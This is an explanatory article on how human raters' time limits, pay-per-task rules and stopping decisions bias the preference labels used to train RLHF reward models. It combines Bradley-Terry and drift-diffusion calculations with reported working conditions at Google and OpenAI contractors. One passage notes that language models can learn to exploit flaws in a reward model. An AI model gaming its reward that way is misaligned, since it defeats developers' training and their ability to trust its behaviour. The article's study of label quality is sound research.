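# How human rater time limits and stopping rules shape the preference data used for reward modelling

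## How rater judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a program that scores the outputs of an AI system, so that developers can train the system to produce outputs with higher scores. Developers fit the reward model to the judgements of raters, who are people paid or asked to say which of two outputs is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Raters have limited time and attention, and they decide for themselves when they have read enough to answer. So, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, their choices are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

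Human judgements of this kind are still used. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks that workers do for the company through data-work platforms.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One output is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and advises the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer output. A preference label records this choice as a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected output. The label would be the same whether the rater looked up the president or merely liked the longer, more careful answer.

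To turn labels into scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add a component that outputs a single number, written r. They then adjust the model's parameters so that preferred outputs get higher numbers than rejected ones. How much higher depends on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two outputs A and B to the same prompt, it gives

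P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An equivalent statement uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other: the log-odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B). Training minimises a loss, which for a single label is

loss = −ln P(preferred chosen over rejected).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred output scores far higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and larger when the rejected output scores higher.

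Suppose 73% of raters choose A. The average loss is lowest when the formula's probability is also 73%, so the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap is about 2.2 if 90% choose A, and 0 if the raters split 50-50. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding 5 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged.

In practice nobody has a hundred raters judge every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each output typically enters only one comparison, so N outputs yield N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model can work with so few comparisons per output because it estimates the 73% from many pairs that are similar in wording, length or subject. Pooling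 pairs in this way also spreads raters' mistakes, so if hurried raters lean towards long answers, the fitted model will favour length in outputs that no rater has seen.

In the last step, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, because the language model can otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. The usual penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If training fully optimises this objective, it multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a gap of 0 leaves them unchanged. Some developers instead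 use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the labels without a separate reward model. It assumes the same link between choices and reward differences, so distortions in the labels affect its result too.

### What an even split can mean

The Bradley-Terry formula treats an even split between raters as equal value. Sun and colleagues identify three conditions this requires. Each output must have a fixed true value for its prompt. Each rater must add a personal bias to each output's value and pick the output with the higher total. The differences between those biases must be independent draws from the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution, whatever the prompt or pair. Stopping early breaks the last condition because it causes larger errors on outputs that take longer to check, and those errors may be skewed in one direction.

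Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons a comparison can be hard, which the formula does not separate. The outputs may be close in value, or there may be a large difference that only a careful rater would notice. Xing represents the effect of limited attention in the second case with an attention multiplier, which scales the reward gap (the difference in value that a rater would find after full consideration).

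In a made-up example, two computer programs look alike, but program B fails on an input that only a patient reader would think of. Among raters who read that far, 90% choose A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If only one rater in five reads that far and the rest pick at random because the programs look equally good to them, A's share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%, and the fitted gap falls to 0.32. With τ at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of A by 1.9, compared with 81 if every rater had read that far. If nobody reads that far, the split is 50-50 and the fitted gap is zero, as it would be for two equally good programs.

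Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, because any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order still picks out the best one. In the example, A still scores higher than B. But real outputs differ in several respects at once, and the order can change if the gap shrinks more for one quality than for another. Suppose B also has neater formatting, which every rater notices and which is worth 0.5 in log-odds. If the fitted score simply adds the two qualities, B scores higher when A's correctness advantage is 0.32, though A would have won easily with an advantage of 2.2.

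Differences of taste can also produce a split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste and unclear prompts, and little of it to rater error. This is a serious objection to blaming haste for every even split, but the researchers assigned these causes by reading the examples afterwards, which cannot show how long a rater looked. One of their examples pairs a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Raters may disagree about it because some like detail and others don't, or because some gave up on the long answer.

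When several raters judge the same pair, developers must also decide whether to give the reward model the share of votes or only the winner. Coyne (2026) draws this distinction in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* and notes that using only the winner can suit a project whose designers regard disagreement as noise. Under a majority vote, a 58% win and a 90% win become the same label. This restores some strength to the hidden difference in the example above, but it gives the same strength to a 58% win that has little basis.

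### From a ranking to pairs

Comparing two outputs at a time is slow because the rater has to take in a new prompt for every label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes having each rater rank between 4 and 9 outputs to the same prompt instead. This method was used for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI system whose training recipe became standard. A ranking of K outputs implies a choice for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs among them, so 4 outputs give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. A rater who judged those 36 pairs separately, reading afresh each time, would read 72 outputs instead of 9.

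The 36 labels from a ranking of nine outputs are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (learned accidents of the training data) after a single pass. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. This does not correct a careless ranking. Each of the K outputs appears in K−1 pairs, so a rater who skims the best of nine outputs and ranks it last produces eight wrong labels.

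### Time limits and the decision to stop

A time limit here means any bound on judging time, and its different forms affect raters differently.

A countdown that closes each comparison after a fixed number of seconds cuts short the long and difficult comparisons but doesn't affect the quick ones. A target average time per comparison lets raters use the time they save on easy comparisons for hard ones. This helps only if raters can tell which comparisons are hard, and a comparison looks easy when they haven't noticed a flaw in one of the responses.

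Pay per task sets no time limit, but raters who work more slowly earn less per hour. At one dollar per comparison, for example, a rater who takes three minutes earns 20 dollars an hour and one who takes six minutes earns 10. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that this form of pay gives raters an incentive to cut corners. Finally, some raters rush because they are bored or want to finish, which no task description records.

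Under any of these limits, the rater still decides when to stop reading, when to stop weighing the outputs, and when to end the session. A rater may stop reading an output after its first paragraph, or make a first-satisfactory choice, taking the first output that seems good enough without fully examining the rest. A rater who has read both outputs to the end can still answer at once or go back and check a claim. A rater who puts off ending the session may judge the last comparisons of a shift while tired. These decisions call for different remedies, because a longer time limit does not help when a rater stopped reading with time to spare, and a break between sessions does not lead raters to check claims.

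### Random and systematic error

Whether these habits matter for the reward model depends on the kind of error they cause. Random error has no consistent direction, so it averages out with more labels. If the true share for A is 73%, the fitted gap has a standard error (its typical distance from the true gap) of about 0.23 with 100 independent labels and about 0.02 with 10,000.

Systematic error pushes many labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Suppose 40% of raters stop after the opening lines and always choose B because it opens more confidently, while the careful 60% choose A 73% of the time. A's overall share is then 44%. As developers collect more labels, the fitted gap settles at −0.25, so the reward model ranks B above A.

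Blind guessing falls between the two because collecting more labels recovers the direction of the preference but leaves its size wrong. The guesses favour neither output, so with enough labels the better one still wins. But they pull its share towards one half, however many labels are collected. In the example of the two programs, a million labels would still give 0.32 instead of 2.2.

Rater error can also reverse a preference even when no rater is biased towards the winner. Casper and colleagues imagine two types of output, A and B. Raters always recognise that A is worth 1. They recognise B's value as 10 in 40% of cases, but miss it in the other 60% and judge the output to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4 even if the missed cases count as 0.

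Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they avoided shortcuts, because raters who take the same shortcut also agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time and call this quite high for such a complex task, but Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters.

Their survey divides the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a different method. It classes simple mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, and proposes reducing them through better working conditions and quality assurance. It calls this classification marginal, because nobody can eliminate human mistakes entirely. Judging outputs that are too difficult for the rater is a separate, fundamental problem in the survey. It cites an experiment in which people with unlimited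 time still missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, so there is a limit to what extra time can achieve.

Calling the problem tractable seems right as far as it goes, but in the same survey Casper and colleagues list the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. Slower, more careful judging costs more, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. The quick labels are the better purchase only where the error is mostly random.

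## What raters and companies report about time limits

Companies that buy rating work rarely publish how much time they allow for it. Most public knowledge of the limits comes from a few leaked instructions and from raters who spoke to journalists or to a union. Much of this testimony concerns Google, because some of its contract workers have been organising a union and talking to the press.

### Reported limits, 2023 to 2026

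In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed six people who worked under contract on Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. Workers shared documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, as OSNews relayed. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task in which workers received a user's question, an AI-generated answer, and a few target sentences with their sources. Google warned in its document that such answers might often misrepresent the evidence or go beyond it. For some tasks, though, workers were instructed to grade from what they already knew or from a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

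In this case the employer wrote the stopping rule, so a rater who approves a wrong dose after a quick search has followed the guidelines, and a longer deadline might not change the grade. The three-minute figure is supported by documents, which makes it more reliable than a worker's recollection. But it is the shortest deadline rather than the usual one, and the workers were auditing answers, which is a different task from choosing between two.

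In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten Google raters who worked through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company. One had 30 minutes per task at first and later 15, for outputs of about 500 words. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* describes another rater from that article, who felt pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. WIRED reported on layoffs among GlobalLogic's raters that month, and Allwork.Space lists strict time limits among the complaints in that report.

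*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, includes first-hand accounts of a five-minute limit. A woman who works on Google projects through Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task and her times closely monitored. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's rating platform, recalled projects with an average turnaround of five minutes in which some tasks involved reading, grading and writing feedback on a text as long as an essay. A rater at Telus, another Google contractor, had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video could be three hours long.

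The most recent and least specific account comes from bianet, a Turkish news site, which in October 2026 described "Victoria", a communications expert whom a talent broker had hired to work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time for each task and did not pay for work that ran over. She withheld her real name because of her contract, and the article does not identify the broker or the lab or give the old or new time limit. It supports little more than the claim that such pay rules still exist on some projects.

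### The cost of a late answer

Raters with the same time limit can face different incentives, depending on how they are paid when they exceed it. The Telus worker believed that pay stopped at the estimated time, so that spending ten minutes on a video with a five-minute estimate earned five minutes' wages. Another Telus worker gave the hourly rate as $14, which would fall to $7 for anyone who regularly took twice the estimate. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the worker received nothing. The former Outlier worker gave the example of a one-hour task, and also described two-hour sessions of trying to make an AI system misbehave, which paid nothing if the worker failed.

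Task expiry is worse for preference data than a limit on paid time. A conscientious rater whose pay stops can still work unpaid for a few more minutes. If the task expires, however, a rater who guesses in the last ten seconds earns the full fee, while one who needs another minute to consider the answer earns nothing. The dataset would record the guess as an ordinary label. If companies apply their "average estimated time" to each task separately, as the Telus worker thought, raters cannot use time saved on easy tasks for hard ones.

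The threat of losing the job can have the same effect as losing pay. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs. Raters on Victoria's project faced both threats and a shortage of work. The workforce tripled while the time per task fell, and other people claimed new tasks within seconds. Her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

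Employers also check accuracy, which limits how much raters can safely rush. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy, although the guidelines did not cover many of the answers they saw. This target deters careless work only if raters know how the employer measures it. In the survey, 50% of respondents called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear and 36% called them very unclear.

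Some raters skip tasks when the time limit is short. More than 60% of respondents skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping protects the accuracy of the remaining labels but changes which comparisons are labelled. If raters mostly skip long or technical outputs and nobody else labels them, the reward model has fewer examples of the outputs most likely to have hidden flaws.

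In December 2024, Google narrowed the conditions under which GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the old guidelines told raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. The new ones told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked the expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form. Google replied that raters can usefully judge qualities such as formatting without knowing the subject. That is true, but a single overall preference doesn't show which qualities the rater judged. If the note isn't kept with the label, a rater's choice between two medical answers based on formatting may train the reward model as if it were based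 on their medical content.

### How common the limits are

The same survey is the only source here for how many workers feel this pressure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on 30 September. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of that group thought the times were often too short for accurate work. If everyone answered both questions, about 110 people had a target, and at least 56 of them, just over a third of the sample, thought it was often too short.

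These shares can't be generalised to the whole industry. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to see it and answer. Fear of retaliation may have kept other dissatisfied workers from responding, and it is unclear which effect was larger. The respondents also included content writers and moderators, whose time limits have no direct connection with preference labels. Some figures are also inconsistent or misdescribed. The share of independent contractors is 23% in one passage and 19% in another, and 31% is described as "nearly a quarter". Small differences in the survey therefore deserve little weight.

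The press interviews are not a representative sample either, and they overlap. Rachael Sawyer, a rater interviewed by the Guardian, also appears in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025, so the Guardian's ten interviewees would be less than 1% of them. A union organiser estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

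Still, the accounts of short limits come from people at several companies over three years, and Bloomberg also had documents, so it is reasonable to believe that some rating projects have limits of three to fifteen minutes. The share of comparisons that raters judge under such limits is unknown.

### How far five minutes goes

Whether five minutes is too short depends mainly on how much the rater has to read. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed, two 500-word outputs take 4 minutes 10 seconds to read. A rater with a five-minute timer then has 50 seconds left to check facts, compare the outputs and record a choice. The table applies the same calculation to the other limits that raters reported.

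| Time limit | Left after reading one 500-word output | Left after reading two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 55 seconds | None; 280 words still unread |
| 5 minutes | 2 min 55 s | 50 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 12 min 55 s | 10 min 50 s |
| 30 minutes | 27 min 55 s | 25 min 50 s |

This calculation is illustrative, because no single rater described all of these conditions. The rater whose timer fell to 15 minutes described the 500-word outputs, while other people reported the shorter limits, for tasks of varying length. The calculation also omits the prompt and any written explanation, which would both reduce the remaining time.

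Small changes in the assumed reading speed or length matter a good deal. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs the whole five minutes to read the two outputs. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces in the previous section total 409 words and take about 1 minute 42 seconds to read at the faster speed, so a five-minute limit has almost no effect on that comparison.

In fifty seconds a rater can notice that an output ignored half of the question, but probably can't look up a drug dose, follow a citation or run a program. The lack of time therefore affects judgments of correctness more than judgments of tone or layout, which a rater can make while reading. A rater with three minutes can't read both outputs in full. One who reads in order finishes the first and stops 220 words into the second, and so misses an error near the end of the second that would have counted against the first.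 Another rater might skim both and miss errors anywhere.

A time limit changes a label only if the rater would have chosen differently with more time. The raters who complained could not know how often that happened, because they never judged the same comparisons with more time. Counting the changed labels requires having the same comparisons judged with more and with less time, as in the experiments that a later section describes.

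### What companies do with the ratings

Google's replies to these reports discuss how the ratings are used but neither give a time limit nor deny one. In December 2024 it told Engadget that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. According to Tangermann, it repeated this to the Guardian in September 2025, saying that the raters' feedback does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". On working conditions, Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, as the raters' employer, is responsible for them. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

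Google's replies do not settle whether some of these ratings become training data, because they mention neither reward models nor preference labels. If Google uses the ratings only to test its products, none of the timers at GlobalLogic affects a reward model, and the testimony is not about reward modelling. But the replies are also consistent with Google using some ratings to train a reward model. Preference labels usually influence a language model through a reward model, and a company could fairly call that influence indirect.

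The raters' accounts don't settle whether their work was used to train reward models either. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 "super raters" whom GlobalLogic assigned to Google's AI products, often graded and rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions for training, according to Fraizer. A model can be trained to imitate rewritten answers, but they are not choices between two outputs. Another GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that the workers had no idea where their work went or what it was for.

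Google's reply also mentioned aggregation, but this would reduce only the random error in hurried ratings. If most hurried raters favour confident openings, averaging their ratings would not remove that preference. A company might then release the chatbot version with the more confident openings, even if it used the average only to compare two versions and not to train a reward model.

The connection with training is clearer at OpenAI, but the evidence about time is weaker. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026), Cox reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real conversations with ChatGPT and rating its responses. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and criticises a set of responses. The required summary makes it harder to skip the prompt, although the contractor can still skim the responses. Cox does not say whether OpenAI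 turns these ratings into labels for a reward model, but their stated purpose is to improve the chatbot rather than only to measure it.

### AI use and deliberate bad choices

Later that month, on 22 September, 404 Media published a report by the same journalist, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Cox spoke to three contractors, who all said that the rules on OpenAI projects forbid reviewers to use AI. Two said that people had been dismissed for letting AI do the work. Cox also obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can include more than ten thousand people.

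The contractor who admitted using AI did not attribute it to time pressure, but said they had needed "a little boost", took no joy in the work and did not feel that it contributed to society. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, did not address time in its reply either. It said that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

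To detect chatbot use, the contractors who review other people's work watch for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished very quickly. Contractors on these projects therefore have a reason not to answer too fast, whereas the raters on Google's projects had reasons not to answer too slowly. A plausible completion time is also poor evidence of care, since someone who has copied an answer from a chatbot can wait before submitting it.

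A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. This is the only testimony that plainly describes false preference labels, and haste was not the cause. The contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. That is about right for one saboteur. Suppose careful raters choose output A 90% of the time. If one rater in a hundred reverses the careful choice, A's share falls to 89.2%, and the fitted gap between the two outputs' scores falls from 2.20 to 2.11. If one rater in five did the same, the gap would be 1.05.

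### Projects with other arrangements

Raters can judge quickly without rushing when the material is short. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, but each clip lasted only one or two seconds, so they could watch both in full and still have a moment to decide. That figure is now of historical interest, because nobody could read two 500-word outputs in five seconds. Readers also set their own pace, so a recorded time does not show how much of each output they read.

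Volunteers with no fixed schedule built Aya, a multilingual collection of prompts and answers from 2024. They mostly wrote and edited answers, so Aya provides little evidence about comparisons, but it shows that a large project can gather human judgements without setting working hours. The volunteers had no wages to lose by taking longer over a difficult answer, but they still had to decide when they had done enough. A rater comparing two outputs without a time limit would have to make the same decision.

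## Theory of when a rater stops weighing two outputs

Even without a time limit, a rater would eventually stop and answer. The standard mathematical account of when this happens is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Psychologists first used it for fast judgements, such as whether most of the dots on a screen are moving left or right, and later for choices between snacks. It predicts both the choice and the time taken, so it shows how a rater's haste would change a preference label.

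### From noisy evidence to an answer

In the model, the rater keeps a running total of net evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for output A and falls with evidence for output B. After t units of time, the total equals vt plus a random amount that is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. The rate v is proportional to the reward gap and is positive if A is better. The random amount represents whatever the rater happens to notice, overlook or misjudge. The rater chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious rater has a higher decision boundary a.

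If the boundary stays constant and the rater starts without a bias, then for two outputs of unequal value

P(better output chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean time to decide = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where v is the rate in favour of the better output and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as av grows. If the outputs are equally good, the choice is a coin toss and the mean time is a².

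When v = 0.5, a rater with a boundary of 2 chooses the better output 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average, where the units are arbitrary. With a boundary of 1, the same rater chooses the better output 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units, which is about 70% less time.

The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2av in place of the difference between the two scores. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the analyst ignores response times. A developer who fits a reward model therefore gets a score gap of 2 from the cautious rater's labels but only 1 from the hasty rater's, although the hasty rater values each output exactly as the cautious rater does. *Time will tell* (2018) describes more generally how the drift-diffusion model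 generates random choices from a fixed utility function.

### Answers at a fixed time

A strict timer can prevent the rater from choosing when to stop. In the simplest version, the rater gathers evidence until time T and then picks whichever output is ahead. The total evidence at T follows a normal distribution with mean vT and variance T, so the chance of picking the better output is Φ(v√T), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With v at 0.5, this chance is 84% at T = 4 and 69% at T = 1. Cutting the time to a quarter therefore cuts the fitted gap by about half, from 1.67 to 0.81.

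The table gives the chance of choosing the better output under each of the two ways of stopping. Where the rater decides when to stop, the mean time is in brackets.

| Evidence rate v | Boundary a = 2 | Boundary a = 1 | Forced at T = 4 | Forced at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 50% (4.00) | 50% (1.00) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% (3.05) | 73% (0.92) | 84% | 69% |
| 1 | 98% (1.93) | 88% (0.76) | 98% | 84% |

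Raters are more accurate for the same average time when they choose when to stop. At v = 0.5, the cautious rater takes 3.05 units on average and is 88% accurate. If a timer forced every answer at 3.05 units, accuracy would be 81%, and reaching 88% would take about 5.6 units. The difference arises because a rater who can choose answers early when the evidence is lopsided and continues when it is balanced. This favours setting a target average time over a fixed time per comparison. Most countdowns fall between a free choice and a fixed time because the rater may answer early but not late.

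### When haste does more than rescale the scores

If every rater halves the boundary on every pair, and the raters share the same values, all fitted gaps halve and the ranking of outputs stays the same. Developers could offset the change by halving the penalty weight τ. A gap of 2 with τ at 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better output by about 55, and so does a gap of 1 with τ at 0.25. But developers would have to know that the raters had hurried, which they can't tell from the labels alone.

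Haste is harder to correct for when it varies between pairs. Suppose raters use a boundary of 2 for pairs of short outputs and 1 for pairs of long ones, and v is 0.5 for both. With τ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better output by 55 for short pairs but by only 7.4 for long pairs. No single value of τ corrects both, and shrinking reward differences unevenly can even reverse a ranking.

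Differences between raters matter most when caution correlates with taste. Suppose half of the raters prefer A (v = +0.5) and use a boundary of 2, while the other half prefer B equally strongly (v = −0.5) and use a boundary of 1. The average rater is indifferent, yet A wins 57.5% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.30 in A's favour, because the slower raters' taste counts for more.

Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one boundary and study what happens when their tastes differ. Even with unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks outputs by how often they win (the Borda rule), which can differ from ranking them by average value. Suppose three in four raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.25) and the rest strongly prefer B (v = −1.25), so that B has the higher average value. A wins 55% of comparisons when everyone uses a boundary of 2, but only 49% when everyone uses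 a boundary of 1. The hastier labels correctly favour B here because longer deliberation makes raters with mild preferences vote for A more consistently. The claim that uniform haste is harmless, or that it is always harmful, therefore depends on raters wanting roughly the same things.

### Why the boundary should fall with time

So far the boundary has been constant. Optimal stopping theory addresses whether a sensible rater would keep it constant. It compares the value of more information with the downside of waiting for it.

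The statistician Abraham Wald solved an early version of this problem in 1947. In his sequential test, observations arrive one at a time and the tester stops once they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Applied to rating, the test assumes the rater knows that one output is better by a fixed amount v but doesn't know which one. If the running total of evidence for A is z, the odds that A is better are e^(2vz), assuming even odds at the start. These odds don't depend on the time taken, so with v at 0.5 and a total of 1, the rater should be 73% sure of A whether one unit of time has passed or sixteen. A long stretch of balanced evidence is just bad luck, and the rater should carry on as if starting afresh. If each further moment carries the same penalty, the best total at which to stop is therefore constant.

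Real raters don't know in advance how far apart two outputs are in value. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a decision-maker who has a bell-shaped prior belief about the value of each option, so the evidence also reveals how far apart the options are. Long deliberation therefore suggests that the outputs are close in value, because a large difference would probably have settled the choice sooner.

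Suppose the rater initially expects v to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With a total of 1 after one unit of time, the rater should be 76% sure that A is better and expect v to be 0.5. With the same total after sixteen units, the rater should be only 60% sure and expect v to be about 0.06. Stopping can still make sense when the rater is less sure, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal outputs does little harm and further weighing is unlikely to change the estimate much.

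Fudenberg and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the best boundary eventually shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/t, though it can rise at first. A higher cost of time lowers the boundary at every moment. When that cost is very high, the boundary's starting height is roughly inversely proportional to it, so doubling the cost of a minute would about halve both the boundary and the fitted gap.

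Fudenberg and colleagues' main result assumes that each moment costs the same, which fits pay per task fairly well when other tasks are waiting. The assumption is less accurate for some of the pay rules that raters described. If pay stops at an estimated time, the cost of continuing jumps at that point. If a task expires without pay, a rater should accept weaker and weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that any stopping boundary is optimal under some pattern of time costs. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from stopping times that raters were careless without also knowing what the time cost them.

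### Why slow choices can be less accurate

In the drift-diffusion model, the log-odds of a correct choice at the moment of stopping equal 2v times the boundary's height at that moment, where v is the drift rate. So, for one pair judged many times, slow choices are as accurate as fast ones if the boundary is constant, and less accurate if it falls over time.

When a dataset mixes pairs, slow choices can also be less accurate overall even with a constant boundary, because fast choices come mostly from pairs with large gaps and slow ones from close pairs. Most preference datasets have few judgements of each pair, so finding that their slow labels are less reliable would be weak evidence that raters lower their boundaries.

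The poor quality of slow labels is a bad reason to shorten the time limit. These labels are poor because the comparisons were close or the early evidence was confusing, and forcing an earlier answer on the same comparisons would make them worse. In the table, accuracy rises with time when someone else sets the stopping time.

### Tests on choices between snacks

Much of the evidence on preferences comes from small experiments with food. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010), 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them, shown as pictures. Afterwards they had to eat the food they chose in one randomly selected trial. They chose the food they had rated higher 78% of the time, and took longer when the two ratings were close, as the model predicts.

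Fudenberg and colleagues fitted their version to the same data. For 36 of the 39 people, a boundary that fell with time described the choices significantly better than a constant one. The direct comparison of speed and accuracy was less decisive, because only 12 people showed a significant difference in mean time between correct and incorrect choices, though all 12 were faster when correct. The rest may have made too few mistakes for a difference to show. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe a later experiment by Bhui, which showed people moving dots and paid them according to how many moved in the direction they chose, so the experimenter knew the true gap between the options. Quick decisions were again more accurate, and a falling boundary again fitted better.

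A good fit to average accuracy and average response time is weak evidence for a constant-boundary model, because such a model can match any pair of these averages. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a test that uses the whole distribution of response times. The test estimates the rate v and the boundary from repeated choices between the same two options, simulates the response times that these would produce and compares them with the observed times. Across several pairs, the model also requires the boundary to be the same for every pair, and the rate for A against B plus the rate for B against C to equal the rate for A against C. This test can't be run on ordinary preference data because, according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times. They add that response times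 could also help to recover reward gaps.

### Looking at one option more than the other

The basic model gives both options equal attention throughout. Krajbich and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found that people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last, even after allowing for the ratings. They explained this by letting the evidence depend on gaze. While a person looks at the left snack, net evidence for it grows at a rate proportional to

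value of left − θ × value of right,

and while the person looks at the right snack, the discount θ applies to the left one. A θ of 1 gives the ordinary model. The best fit for the whole group was 0.3, so people counted the snack they weren't looking at for less than a third of its value. Separate fits for each person averaged 0.52, which suggests a milder effect for many of them.

The discount can produce a wrong choice even when the person values both snacks correctly. If the left snack is worth 5, the right one is worth 8 and θ is 0.3, the evidence moves left at a rate of 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 while the person looks at the left snack, and right at 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 while they look at the right one. The better snack has the advantage when looking time is equal, but if the person looks left more than about 71% of the time, the evidence moves on average towards the worse snack.

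Gaze might instead follow the choice, since someone who has already settled on a snack may look at it while reaching for the button. Krajbich and colleagues found that people were no more likely to look first at the better snack, but were more likely to choose the snack they saw first if that first look was longer. This is evidence against gaze only following choice. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites further evidence that looking causes part of the bias, and *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified brain signals of accumulated value. However, the gaze model predicts that people will favour the last-seen snack more strongly when they like both snacks a lot, and the data of Krajbich and colleagues do not show this. Gaze probably both influences the choice and follows it.

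People may also have good reasons to give options unequal attention. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) calculated in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* that it is worth sampling options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. On this view, a rater who has read one output closely and skimmed the other should go back to the skimmed one if it still looks promising.

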